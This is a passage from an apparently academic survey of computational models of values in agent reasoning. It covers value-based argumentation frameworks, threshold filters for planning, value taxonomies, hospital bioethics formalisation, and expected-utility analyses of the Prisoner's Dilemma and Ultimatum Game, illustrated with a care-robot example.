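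Hal does not know whether Carla has money, so he has to consider every state he might be in. If he has money, he can be sure of acting rightly only by compensating her, since she may be unable to buy more insulin. If he has none, neither taking the insulin nor leaving it is certain to be right. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it excusable in that case, because if Carla could buy more, leaving it would put her money before his life.

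### How much depends on the modeller

Someone has to supply the arguments, attacks and values from which the conclusions mechanically follow. A computer simulation of the case exposed gaps in the model. The model needed an extra proposition about whether insulin was on sale, to stop Hal from simply buying some. It also needed three levels of health, because otherwise Carla could die after Hal had compensated her but before she could buy insulin.

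Missing arguments can change the outcome too. Bench-Capon's original version of the case used six arguments and two values, life and property. The argument that Hal must compensate Carla was accepted under either ranking of the values, and Bench-Capon calls such arguments *objectively acceptable*. But its acceptance depended on another argument, that taking the insulin endangered Carla's own life. If Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, that argument no longer applies, and an audience that puts life first no longer requires Hal to compensate her.

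*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* notes that Bench-Capon has also drawn the attacks in this case both as a chain and as a circle. The study asked Argentine students about a version with four arguments. In the first experiment, with 64 students, 72% linked the argument from necessity to the right to life alone, as Bench-Capon would. They agreed much less about the argument that taking the insulin is acceptable if the taker replaces it, with 38% choosing life alone and 31% choosing both life and property, although the framework allows each argument only one value.

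The study then used the students' own answers about values and defeats to predict which arguments they would accept. For students who gave each argument at most one value, the framework's predictions were correct 69.6% of the time. Predictions that used only the values and their ranking, without the attacks, did about as well, at 71.9%. In a second experiment, with 62 students, the framework did better than the values alone, at 69.4% compared with 62.9%. The evidence that people pay attention to attacks is therefore mixed. The framework may still be a good standard for reasoning, since people often reason badly. But if a care robot justified its actions this way, the resident might not connect its arguments with the same values as the designer did.

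### Where the ranking comes from

The framework can't settle the debate about income tax because it takes the ranking of equality and enterprise as an input. Atkinson and colleagues quote the philosopher John Searle's objection that preferences typically result from practical reasoning, so a theory of such reasoning can't take them for granted. People often find out which value matters more to them by thinking about a case like Hal's.

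In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon respond by allowing arguments about the values and their ordering, so that a ranking can emerge from the debate. For example, the resident might argue that privacy should come first in the bathroom because the home is theirs. People can then challenge the ranking, but someone still has to judge the arguments about it.

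Values may also influence a debate earlier, when agents construct their arguments. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* considers courts in which judges disagree about the outcome, or agree about it for different reasons, and argues that a judge's values can determine which arguments the judge can construct. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek likewise let values shape each agent's arguments as well as which attacks succeed. If this is right, two agents who agree on the facts may still start from different arguments, and a dispute that seems to be about priorities may have begun when they constructed those arguments.

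In many settings, agents also have to follow rules. *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2022) develops arguments that show why an obligation holds despite norms to the contrary. A robot could use such an argument to explain why it had to call the nurse despite a rule against disturbing the resident. *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation* (van Berkel, 2026) brings values into this work.

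*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) models norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives that conduct can promote to different degrees. It also notes that a norm may fail to promote the value it exists for. For example, a ban on cameras in bathrooms would do little for privacy if the robot listened through the wall. Sometimes the reasons leave more than one option open, as when both Hal and Carla have money. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of balancing reasons to explain when several options are permissible and how to choose among them, and sketches how the method might apply to a judge's discretion in child custody cases.

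### Giving reasons for the marks

The marks are also an input. In the 2007 version, a plus or a minus is a label with no reasons attached, so two agents who mark the same transition differently have different models and cannot debate which is right. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values* (2016) replaces δ with explicit rules that connect values to goals.

One set of rules defines goals in terms of basic propositions. In the train example, "crash" is true when both trains are in the tunnel. A goal can have several definitions, so there can be more than one way to achieve it. An agent may want to make a goal true, make it false, keep it true or keep it false. A second set of rules connects goals to values. For example, a transition demotes safety if "crash" is false before it and true after it. If no rule applies, the transition is neutral.

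Agents can also have different rules for the same value. Mary and Jane are each offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous, while their partners stay in Britain. They agree on the facts and recognise the same values, including money and happiness. Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, so she takes the job. Mary's rule is that being separated from her partner demotes happiness, so she stays if she ranks happiness above money. Mary can ask Jane whether she would really be happy so far from her partner.

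If they persuade each other, both rules apply, so moving promotes happiness and also demotes it. They would then have to rank the rules as well as the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that one option is to rank avoiding losses above making gains, as people often do.

The rules can also include thresholds. Two employees may both rank money above leisure, but one always wants more of each, while the other stops wanting more money once they have enough. If both already have enough money, only the first will give up leisure to work overtime.

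This refinement separates disagreements about what a value means from disagreements about how to rank it, which the bare marks did not distinguish. The nurse might think that opening the bathroom door demotes privacy only if someone sees the resident undressed, while the daughter thinks that any entry without consent does. With explicit rules, they can see that they mean different things by privacy, even if they rank it equally. But someone has to write each rule, and each rule still marks a whole transition.

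## Defining a value by the conditions that satisfy it

Wyner and colleagues object that, in the AATS, a mark on a whole transition does not show which proposition is responsible for it. When the robot opens the bathroom door, "door shut" becomes false and "robot can see inside" becomes true, and either change could explain the minus for privacy. A designer needs to know which, because a robot that opened the door with its cameras off would cause only the first change. Wyner and colleagues add that a plus does not show whether a value has already been promoted enough. One beer can promote happiness, for example, but eight lead to a hangover. No mark records that the drinker was already happy enough after the first beer, even if a modeller gives the eighth a minus.

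The rules that Atkinson and Bench-Capon introduced in 2016 answer part of this, since each rule connects a value to a named goal and can include a threshold. Wyner and colleagues also discuss a later version of the AATS, from *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021). That version distinguishes maximising values, which an agent always wants more of, from satisficing values, which need only reach a sufficient level. Wyner and colleagues object that this approach is very complex and still has trouble representing a value that needs no further promotion. They give no worked comparison to support this, so the case for their alternative depends on how well it performs.

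### A threshold for each value

Their approach, *value-based formal reasoning*, attaches values to single propositions. As in the coffee example, the importance of a value to an agent serves as a threshold. The agent gives every proposition a weight for each value, and a proposition is acceptable if none of its weights falls below the threshold for that value. If t(v) is the threshold for value v, and w(p, v) is the weight of proposition p for that value, the acceptable set is:

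{p : there is no value v for which w(p, v) < t(v)}

In Wyner and colleagues' example, an agent has two values, Q and P, which could stand for privacy and law enforcement. The threshold is 1 for Q and 2 for P.

| Proposition | Weight for Q (threshold 1) | Weight for P (threshold 2) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

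The excess weight of p1 for Q can't make up for the shortfall on P, although it could in a weighted sum. Beer fits the scheme if "has drunk one beer" has a high weight for happiness and "has drunk eight beers" has a low one. If "has drunk two beers" also has a high enough weight, the agent has no reason to prefer two beers to one.

An agent can enter a question mark where a value has no bearing on a proposition. For example, privacy has no bearing on whether the light is on. A comparison with a question mark never counts as a shortfall, so the proposition passes. This is convenient but risky, because the robot will be very permissive if its designer enters question marks for everything they haven't considered.

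Defining values by their conditions requires far fewer judgements than marking transitions. In the earlier example with ten propositions, three agents and five values, marking transitions could require 327,680 marks. Defining the values by conditions requires 50 weights and five thresholds per agent, or 165 numbers for all three.

Thresholds and weights also help locate disagreements. Wallner and colleagues, who use the same filter, give an example in which two agents assess one proposition against two values:

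| Agent | First value: weight / threshold | Second value: weight / threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Accepts |
| β | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | Rejects |

Both agents give the proposition a weight of 2 for the second value, but β requires a 3. Similarly, the nurse and the resident's daughter might agree on how private an open bathroom door is but disagree on how much privacy is enough.

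Agents can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons. In another of Wallner and colleagues' examples, two agents accept the same conclusion, but each answers the only objection by relying on a premise that the other finds unacceptable. A robot could truthfully report that the nurse and the daughter agree, but whichever explanation it gave, one of them would reject it.

Using the filter in arguments also risks wishful thinking. When an agent finds a premise unacceptable, Wallner and colleagues' method removes it and adds its negation. This is reasonable for a proposal such as "share the video with the family", but not for a fact. A robot that found "resident on floor" unacceptable would argue that the resident was not on the floor. The designer can avoid this problem by storing observed facts as axioms, which are premises that arguments can't attack and values can't filter.

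### Planning with acceptable propositions

Wyner and colleagues build this filter into STRIPS. Their basic rule is that an action may make a proposition true only if the agent finds that proposition acceptable. Everything that the agent's goal requires to be true must be acceptable too. In their example, the agent from the first table starts in the state {p1, p2} and wants p4 to be true. It has the first three of these operators, and Wyner and colleagues then add the fourth:

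| Operator | Must be true | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | p1, p2 | p3 | p1 |
| O2 | p2 | p3 | – |
| O3 | p3 | p4 | – |
| O3′ | p3 | p1, p4 | – |

With the first three operators, there are two ways to reach the goal in two steps:

- O1 then O3: {p1, p2} → {p2, p3} → {p2, p3, p4}
- O2 then O3: {p1, p2} → {p1, p2, p3} → {p1, p2, p3, p4}

The basic rule allows both plans because they add only p3 and p4. It excludes O3′, which would also achieve the goal but make p1 true. A small test program that Wyner and colleagues wrote in the logic programming language Prolog finds the same two plans whether or not O3′ is available.

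The second plan leaves p1 true by inertia. Wyner and colleagues therefore define a stricter rule, under which an action that requires an unacceptable proposition must also make that proposition false. O1 satisfies this rule because it requires p1 and makes it false.

But the stricter rule doesn't exclude the second plan. Neither O2 nor O3 requires p1, so the rule doesn't constrain them, and p1 remains as before. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may remove only some of the unacceptable propositions. They describe a range of policies, from a "liberal" one that ignores unacceptable propositions to a "totalitarian" one that removes them all. The stricter rule falls between these two.

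The stricter rule could also do harm in the care home. Suppose that "call the nurse" requires the resident to be on the floor, and the robot's safety threshold makes "resident on floor" unacceptable. Calling the nurse does not get the resident off the floor, so the rule forbids the call. The designer could remove the precondition, but the robot could then call the nurse when nobody had fallen.

### What the filter misses

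The basic rule covers what an action adds but not what it deletes. Suppose the agent in the example also had an operator that required p2, made p4 true and p2 false. This operator would reach the goal in one step and leave the state {p1, p4}. The agent would have lost p2, which it accepted, and kept p1, which it rejected, yet the operator passes both rules.

The basic rule also allows a robot to open the bathroom door with its cameras off, because the action doesn't make anything unacceptable true. It does make "door shut" false, which may be what the resident minds.

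Forbidding actions that delete acceptable propositions would be too strict. "Robot at door" is acceptable because nobody objects to it, so under such a rule the robot could never leave the door. Another option is to give weights to negated propositions, such as "door not shut", but Wallner and colleagues warn that this is difficult. For example, not flying may seem good for the environment, but someone who isn't flying could be taking a cruise, which is not good for the environment.

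The filter also can't rank the plans that pass it. In the example, the first plan is better for the agent than the second, but Wyner and colleagues leave choosing between executable actions to future work. A planner could count the unacceptable propositions in each final state and choose the first plan, which has none, over the second, which has one. But it would then treat a disappointing coffee and a death as equally bad. The model can't measure the size of each shortfall, because its scale orders weights but does not define the distance between them.

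If no plan passes the filter, the robot has no guidance. Suppose "robot can see inside" falls below the resident's threshold for privacy. The robot can't use any action that makes it true, however long the resident has been silent. If the designer lowers the threshold enough for the proposition to pass, privacy never prevents the robot from opening the door. The filter can't distinguish an emergency from an ordinary bath because each proposition has the same weight whatever else is true. Wyner and colleagues allow complex propositions, so the designer could write one for "robot can see inside while the resident is well", but each one would add to the work the approach was meant to save.

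Because the rule applies to every action, it also blocks plans that cause a problem and then fix it. For example, if the robot plans to open the door, call the nurse and close the door again, the filter rejects the first step even though the final state may be acceptable. Morgan and Wyner point out that an agent planning for a longer-term goal may have to take a suboptimal action in the short term. Wyner and colleagues recognise the difficulty and leave open whether the values an agent aims to achieve can justify such an action.

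Wyner and colleagues suggest that two agents can cooperate if both accept the propositions in the intermediate and final states. Each additional agent can make this filter more restrictive, because the set of propositions that everyone accepts can only shrink or stay the same. In a household with a resident, a nurse, a daughter and a robot, the filter might exclude every useful plan.

### Values as taxonomies

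In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) break a broad value down until a program can check whether behaviour satisfies it. They represent each value as a *taxonomy*, a graph that runs from general concepts to specific ones and ends in checkable properties. A concept can come under more than one general concept. For example, equal treatment comes under both social justice and equality.

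Their main example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. The taxonomy grew as different communities considered using the app, and Osman and d'Inverno added the branch for rewards as an illustration:

| General concept | More specific concept | Checkable property |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p1: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help |
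| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p2: a member's requests are in proportion to the times they were chosen to help |
| Fair treatment | Balanced division of labour | p3: tasks are spread almost evenly among the volunteers |
| Fair treatment | Fitting reward | None yet |

The difference between p1 and p2 matters to people who often volunteer but are never chosen. Under p2, the app might stop them from asking for help, whereas under p1 they get credit for offering. The branch for fitting reward has no property, so it doesn't affect the program's assessment, however much users care about it.

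Properties can apply to actions as well as outcomes. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a rule that lying is never acceptable. A taxonomy for privacy in the care home could include the property that nobody enters an occupied bathroom without consent. The robot's intrusion would violate this property even if the robot changed nothing in the room.

Each node in the taxonomy can have an importance from −1, for something people oppose, to 1, for something that matters most to them. The importance of a general concept must be an average of the importance of the concepts directly below it, so an algorithm can fill in missing numbers. For example, if fairness has an importance of 0.6 and reciprocity, one of its two branches, has 0.9, then the other branch, fair treatment, must have 0.3. If someone has already entered a different number, the algorithm reports an error.

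When a value's importance is the average of its branches' importance, adding a minor branch lowers it, even if people care about the value as much as before. For example, if fairness has a single branch with an importance of 0.9, its own importance is also 0.9. Adding a second branch with an importance of 0.1 reduces this to 0.5.

Importance can also change with context, which the threshold filter does not allow for. In the community that supports older people, p1 and p2 have an importance of 0 and p3 has 0.9. A context applies when certain properties are true, so a care home could reduce the importance of unaccompanied bathing when a resident has not answered for some time. The robot would then not need a separate rule for every combination of circumstances.

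Each taxonomy belongs to a person or a group, and an agent can also keep one for what it believes someone else values. The robot could store its maker's privacy taxonomy alongside its best guess at the resident's. Osman and d'Inverno don't specify how a group should choose a shared taxonomy, but they suggest that a company might define one for its robot, a hospital board might agree on one, and the users of an app might vote on one.

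### Scoring behaviour against a taxonomy

To measure how well someone's behaviour aligns with a value, Osman and d'Inverno combine the importance of each property with the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it. With n properties, the formula is:

alignment = (I₁s₁ + I₂s₂ + … + Iₙsₙ) / n

Here I is a property's importance and s is its degree of satisfaction, from 0 to 1. In their example, a mutual-aid community has incentives for volunteering that work only moderately well, so p1 has a satisfaction of 0.5. Its rules for sharing out tasks work much better, so p3 has 0.9. The importance of p1 is 1 and that of p3 is 0.5, which gives:

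(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This number is hard to interpret on its own. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance. Adding a property can also lower the score even when the community satisfies that property well. This community would score 0.5 on p1 alone, so including its success at sharing out tasks makes it appear less fair. Dividing by total importance would raise its score to 0.95 / 1.5 ≈ 0.63 and make a perfect score 1. With the current formula, scores are comparable only if they use the same properties and importances.

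The formula uses only the properties at the bottom of the taxonomy. The concepts above them help people discuss what fairness means. Osman and d'Inverno mention a variant that also multiplies each property by the number of paths leading to it. A property under equal treatment would then count twice if social justice and equality were both in the taxonomy.

A good result on one property can also offset a bad one on another, which the threshold filter would not allow. The score could therefore be high even when some members constantly ask for help and never offer any. Supplying the degrees of satisfaction also requires a model of how the community behaves, such as a transition system, so the taxonomy replaces only the marks on that system.

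The uHelp example also shows how easily a definition can go wrong. Osman and d'Inverno describe p1 as a safeguard against people who ask for more help than they offer, but their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to exceed 1, which is true of exactly those people. Their measure of satisfaction has the same problem, since it rises as requests outnumber offers. This is probably a slip, and a reader can spot it because the definition is explicit. A program that used the formula as written would reward the behaviour users wanted to discourage.

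### Defining medical values at a Barcelona hospital

Osman's project with doctors at Hospital del Mar tries to define medical values by the conditions that satisfy them. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues) starts from the hospital's five-level scale for how intensively to treat a patient. Level 1 places no limits on treatment, while level 5 provides only comfort care at the end of life. The proposed system would show a doctor whether an action follows the scale and which values the action promotes or demotes, but the doctor would still make the decision.

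The doctors used the four principles of beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice, and added cost efficiency, control of symptoms and quality of life. One case they labelled was that of a frail 73-year-old with less than six months to live, who entered the hospital at level 4, which allows only palliative care and the treatment of symptoms. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable. The doctors judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, control of symptoms and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also concluded that the patient should have been at level 3.

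In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe how they tried to turn such judgements into formulas. They held discussions with three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024. For beneficence and non-maleficence, they compare the patient's condition before and after treatment. One simple option is to subtract the later value of each relevant variable from the earlier one and add up the differences. Suppose discomfort falls from 3 to 1 while frailty rises from 2 to 3. The total is (3 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 1, which counts as an improvement.

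This works only if lower numbers are better for every variable. On the hospital's index of independence, higher numbers are better, so a patient who became more independent would appear to have got worse. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore say that someone must design and normalise the range of each variable. They describe the equations for these two principles as clear, but they have settled only the general form of the equations, not the exact functions.

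Three norms define autonomy, because it depends on duties. The patient must be informed unless they choose not to be, their wishes must be respected, and nobody may coerce or persuade them to accept or refuse treatment. The medical team judges whether each norm was followed and records a 1 or a 0, and a weighted sum could combine the results. People therefore still make the hardest judgement, such as whether a family pressured a patient.

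They found no norms for justice, partly because it requires comparing a patient's treatment with that of similar patients. Yet the three doctors ranked justice as the most important of the four principles, according to Osman and d'Inverno, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. The system is thus least able to assess the principle these doctors put first. A fixed ranking also fits poorly with the ethical theory the project adopts, under which clinicians weigh the principles afresh in each case.

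Because the discussions took so long and reflected the views of only three people, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a larger study. Medical professionals would review 75 real cases to find conflicts between values, and the researchers would vary these cases to create about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses would first predict how the proposed treatments would change the patients' conditions, then judge whether each treatment promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. Three people would judge each case, giving 450 sets of judgements.

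An algorithm would then search for the formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for each additional operation. The penalty favours formulas that people can read. It should also reduce overfitting, which is a risk with only 150 cases and more than a dozen variables, many measured both before and after treatment.

The formulas can use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which makes it hard to separate benefit from harm. In the example above, the patient gained 2 points on discomfort and lost 1 on frailty. A natural formula for beneficence would count only the gain, and one for non-maleficence only the loss, so a treatment could promote beneficence and demote non-maleficence, as the catheter did. Counting only gains requires an operation such as "the larger of this number and zero", which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave to future work. Without it, the search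 could separate the two principles only by giving them different variables or finding a more complicated formula.

The study also assumes that a patient's diagnosis does not affect these judgements once the other variables are known. The participants would see the diagnosis when predicting the effects of treatment but not when judging the values, so their answers couldn't test this assumption.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report no formulas from the study. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) labels clinical choices with the same four principles to test language models, but it defines each label in a sentence. For example, a choice promotes autonomy if it upholds or expands the patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care.

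## Choosing an action when the outcome depends on other agents

Any definition of a value applies to an outcome, and no agent in a multi-agent system chooses the outcome alone. The care robot can call the nurse, but the call promotes safety only if the nurse comes. An argument for calling, built with the scheme from the AATS, supports the robot's action by citing a transition that already includes the nurse's response.

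Atkinson and Bench-Capon added their seventeenth critical question, whether the other agents are guaranteed to do their part, to expose this gap. An argument that relies on joint action j in state q is open to this objection if there is another joint action k in which the agent does the same thing but τ(q, k) ≠ τ(q, j). In the train example, the objection applies to moving the eastbound train in state q₆, which is safe only if the westbound train moves too.

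This question belongs to epistemic reasoning because it concerns what will happen, not which outcome is best. Its formal condition requires only that a different outcome exists. The objection can therefore be raised however unlikely the other response is, and even if both outcomes have the same marks.

### Predicting others from their values

One reply to the objection is that the nurse will come because the nurse's own values favour coming. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, explain that to predict this, the robot would need to know how the nurse models the situation, how the nurse ranks the values, and what the nurse believes about the current state and about what everyone else, including the robot, will do. It would need the same information about every other agent who could affect the outcome. The robot could assume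 that the others are like itself, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite work showing that agents who do this tend to perform badly.

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) uses other agents' values to decide whom to rely on when there is no track record. Agent A's trust in agent B is the number of values they share minus the number of A's values that conflict with B's. In the paper's example, A holds values a, b, c and d, B holds a, b, e, f and g, and c conflicts with both e and f. A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1. By the same formula, B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of B's values conflict with A's.

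This could help the robot choose between two nurses, but only if it already knows their values. Chhogyal and colleagues assume that someone has explicitly programmed every agent's values. The trust score also isn't a probability, so the robot can't tell from a score of 1 how likely the nurse is to answer the call.

### Arguing from every possible response

In 2016, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, proposed a way to argue without predicting a particular response. The agent collects all the transitions that contain its own action, one for each way the others might respond, and bases its argument on the whole set. This gives four forms of argument, which the robot could use about calling the nurse:

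| Form | Condition on the set of transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to promote | Every transition promotes the value | Call, because that promotes openness with the staff |
| Can promote | At least one promotes it | Call, because that can promote safety |
| Cannot promote | None promotes it | Don't call, because that cannot promote privacy |
| Can demote | At least one demotes it | Don't call, because that risks demoting privacy |

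If the agent knows something about the probabilities, it can replace "can" with "is likely to" or "may possibly".

When there are several other agents, Atkinson and Bench-Capon keep the set manageable by grouping joint actions that contain the same action by the reasoning agent and lead to the same state. If a proposal needs a majority, for example, it doesn't matter who votes for it. The voting rule still affects the probability that the proposal passes. If five people each independently have a five-in-six chance of accepting an offer, a majority will accept about 96% of the time, but all five will accept only about 40% of the time.

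Grouping joint actions by the resulting state can ignore a difference that the agent cares about. In the 2017 version, a mark can depend on the joint action as well as on the states before and after it, so an activity can have value in itself. If Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not, they have fish whichever of them goes, but only Tom's going promotes pleasure. A third person who stays at home in both cases and wants the others to enjoy themselves would prefer that Tom goes, but the grouping would treat the two cases as the same.

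To compare actions, the agent gives each value a weight and calculates an expected utility. If p is the probability of the response it hopes for, the formula is:

expected utility = p × (utility of the desired outcome) + (1 − p) × (utility of the worst outcome)

This formula is exact when there are only two possible outcomes. With more, it gives a lower bound on expected utility, and choosing the action with the highest lower bound can be far too cautious. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of a result worth 10, a 49% chance of one worth 9 and a 1% chance of one worth −10. Its true expected utility is 9.31, but the formula gives 0, so the agent would prefer an action certain to yield 1.

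### Guilt and self-esteem in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Atkinson and Bench-Capon test the approach on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

They mark three values for each player. Money is promoted by a payoff above 1, the least that a defector can get, and demoted by a payoff below 1. A player who defects against a cooperator feels guilty, which demotes the value they call guilt. A player who cooperates with a defector loses self-esteem, having been taken advantage of. For player 1, the marks are:

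| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Money | Guilt | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | + | = | = |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | − | = | − |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | + | − | = |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | = | = | = |

As an illustration built on this table, let each plus count as 1 and each minus as −1, and let player 1 give money, guilt and self-esteem the weights m, g and s. If player 2 cooperates with probability p, the expected scores are:

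- Cooperate: pm − (1 − p)(m + s)
- Defect: p(m − g)

Cooperation is better when pg > (1 − p)(m + s). With m = 1, s = 0.5 and g = 1, this becomes p > 1.5(1 − p), so player 1 should cooperate if the chance that player 2 will cooperate is above 0.6.

But the marks omit most of the incentive to defect. Payoffs of 3 and 5 both count as "promoted", so defecting against a cooperator appears to earn nothing extra. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, include the size of each gain or loss by measuring payoffs from the baseline of 1. Mutual cooperation then promotes a player's money by 2, and defecting against a cooperator promotes it by 4. The condition for cooperating becomes p(g − 2m) > (1 − p)(m + s). With the same weights, the left side is never positive, so player 1 should always defect. The weight on guilt would have to rise from 1 to 3 to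 restore the threshold of 0.6.

### Caring about the other player's money

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own calculations use the amounts, and they add the other player's money as something player 1 may care about. They leave self-esteem out of these three cases:

| What player 1 values | Cooperate | Defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 3p − 1 | 4p | Defect |
| Own money, and the other's at half weight | 1 + 2p | 3.5p | Cooperate if p is below 2/3 |
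| The same, and guilt at full weight | 1 + 2p | 2.5p | Cooperate |

In the middle row, player 1 should cooperate when player 2 is likely to defect, which is the reverse of the earlier result for guilt. Guilt about exploiting a cooperator gives player 1 no reason to cooperate with a defector, but caring about player 2's money does, because cooperating with a defector raises the defector's payoff from 1 to 5. Learning that player 2 is trustworthy can therefore count for or against cooperating, depending on which value player 1 holds.

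Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these comparisons back into arguments an adviser could put to a player. The strongest is that an action has the higher expected utility whatever the other player does. A weaker argument is that the action is better when p is above or below a crossover point. The weakest is that the action's expected utility is always positive, which shows only that it does no harm on average. The player can object that the adviser has left out a value, included an irrelevant one or given one the wrong weight.

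Such an exchange can show how much the weights matter. If w is the weight on the other player's money and no other value is added, defecting is never worse when w is 0.25 or less, and cooperating is never worse when w is at least 2/3. Between these limits, cooperating is better when p < (4w − 1)/(w + 1). Two advisers who put w at 0.7 and 0.9 can both recommend cooperating without settling their disagreement or estimating p.

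For weights between the limits, they do need an estimate of p. Atkinson and Bench-Capon correctly say that their method requires no assumptions about other agents' beliefs and preferences, but it can still require an assumption about their behaviour. Their critical question for this case is whether p is on the right side of the crossover, which is a numerical version of the seventeenth question. Past behaviour is one source for such an estimate. In the model described in *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data* (McElreath, 2004), people use past bargaining in their society to estimate how often others will reject an offer. The care robot could similarly use a record of how often the nurse has answered its calls, if it had been in the house long enough to have one.

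### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a respondent. If the respondent accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer. People seldom play this way. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and respondents rejected 16% of offers.

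Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain the proposer's choice with six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, the proposer's generosity, and equality. They sort offers into four sizes. The marks below follow the 2017 article, with one correction:

| Offer | If the respondent accepts | If the respondent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | + both players' money, generosity, respondent's contentment; − equality | + generosity; − proposer's money and contentment |
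| Equal (50%) | + both players' money, generosity, respondent's contentment, equality | + generosity; − proposer's money and contentment |
| Fair (35% to 50%) | + both players' money; − equality | − proposer's money |
| Low (under 35%) | + both players' money, proposer's contentment; − equality, respondent's contentment | − proposer's money and contentment |

The correction adds a plus for equality when the respondent accepts an equal offer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon define equality as promoted when both players receive the same amount, but no joint action in their table promotes it. Read literally, their definition would also count every rejected offer as promoting equality, since both players then get nothing. The 2016 table also left out the proposer's loss of contentment when the respondent rejects an equal or very high offer, an error the article fixes.

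A set of weights, or *value profile*, then determines which offer has the highest expected utility. According to the model, for example, a proposer who values only their own money should always make a low offer. One who cares mostly about generosity should make an equal offer, because it promotes generosity as much as a very high offer and costs less.

These results use the same probability of acceptance for all four offers, although Oosterbeek and colleagues found that respondents reject larger shares less often. This matters most for selfish proposers. Suppose the sum is $10, and respondents accept every equal offer but reject half of all $1 offers. The $1 offer earns the proposer $4.50 on average and the equal offer earns $5, so a proposer who cares only about money should split the sum equally, contrary to the model's recommendation.

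### Fitting the profiles to fifteen societies

To evaluate the model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon used data from Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, who ran the game in small-scale societies in 12 countries. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. Two features of economic life, how much people gained from cooperating in production and how much they relied on markets, explained 68% of the variation in average offers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represented cooperation by a high weight on generosity and market exchange by a high weight on the respondent's contentment. They then wrote profiles for particular societies:

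| Society | Values with the most weight | Model's choice | Most common offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | Generosity | Equal | 50% | 58% |
| Orma | Respondent's contentment | Equal | 50% | 44% |
| Machiguenga | Own money only | Low | 15% and 25% | 26% |
| Aché | Own money, generosity | Equal | 50% and 40% | 51% |
| Hadza | Own money, other's money | Equal, or low if acceptance is likely | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one | 40% and 27% |
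| Gnau and Au | Proposer's contentment | Fair, or low if acceptance is likely | Gnau 40%, Au 30% | Gnau 38%, Au 43% |

The model appears to fit the Hadza data. It switches from equal to low offers when the probability of acceptance passes 0.4, and respondents accepted only one of the five offers of 20% or less in the large camp, but 11 of 16 in the small camp. However, Henrich and colleagues found that Hadza proposers came close to the offer that would maximise their income, so they may have predicted accurately what others would reject without giving any weight to equality.

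The switch is also hard to check. The Hadza profile gives weight only to money and equality. If the proposer lost the same amount from a rejection whatever the offer, changing the probability of acceptance could not change which offer was best. The switch must therefore come from differences in the amounts lost, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the order in which the offers promote each player's money, not the amounts.

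The Gnau and Au of Papua New Guinea are a weaker case. Au respondents rejected fewer offers than Gnau respondents, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the most common Au offer was lower, which fits their model. But the average Au offer was higher. In the model, a fair offer is the best choice here because it is the only one whose rejection leaves the proposer's contentment unaffected. If a fair offer counted as a "good" one, the proposer would resent its rejection too, and that advantage would disappear. Henrich and colleagues explain the rejections by the recipient's anxiety about owing a favour, which has little to do with the proposer's contentment.

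The Aché provide better evidence that values matter. Their respondents rejected none of 51 offers, including several low ones, so fear of rejection is a poor explanation for an average offer of 51%. This supports the idea that people care about more than money, but it doesn't support the particular weights in the profile.

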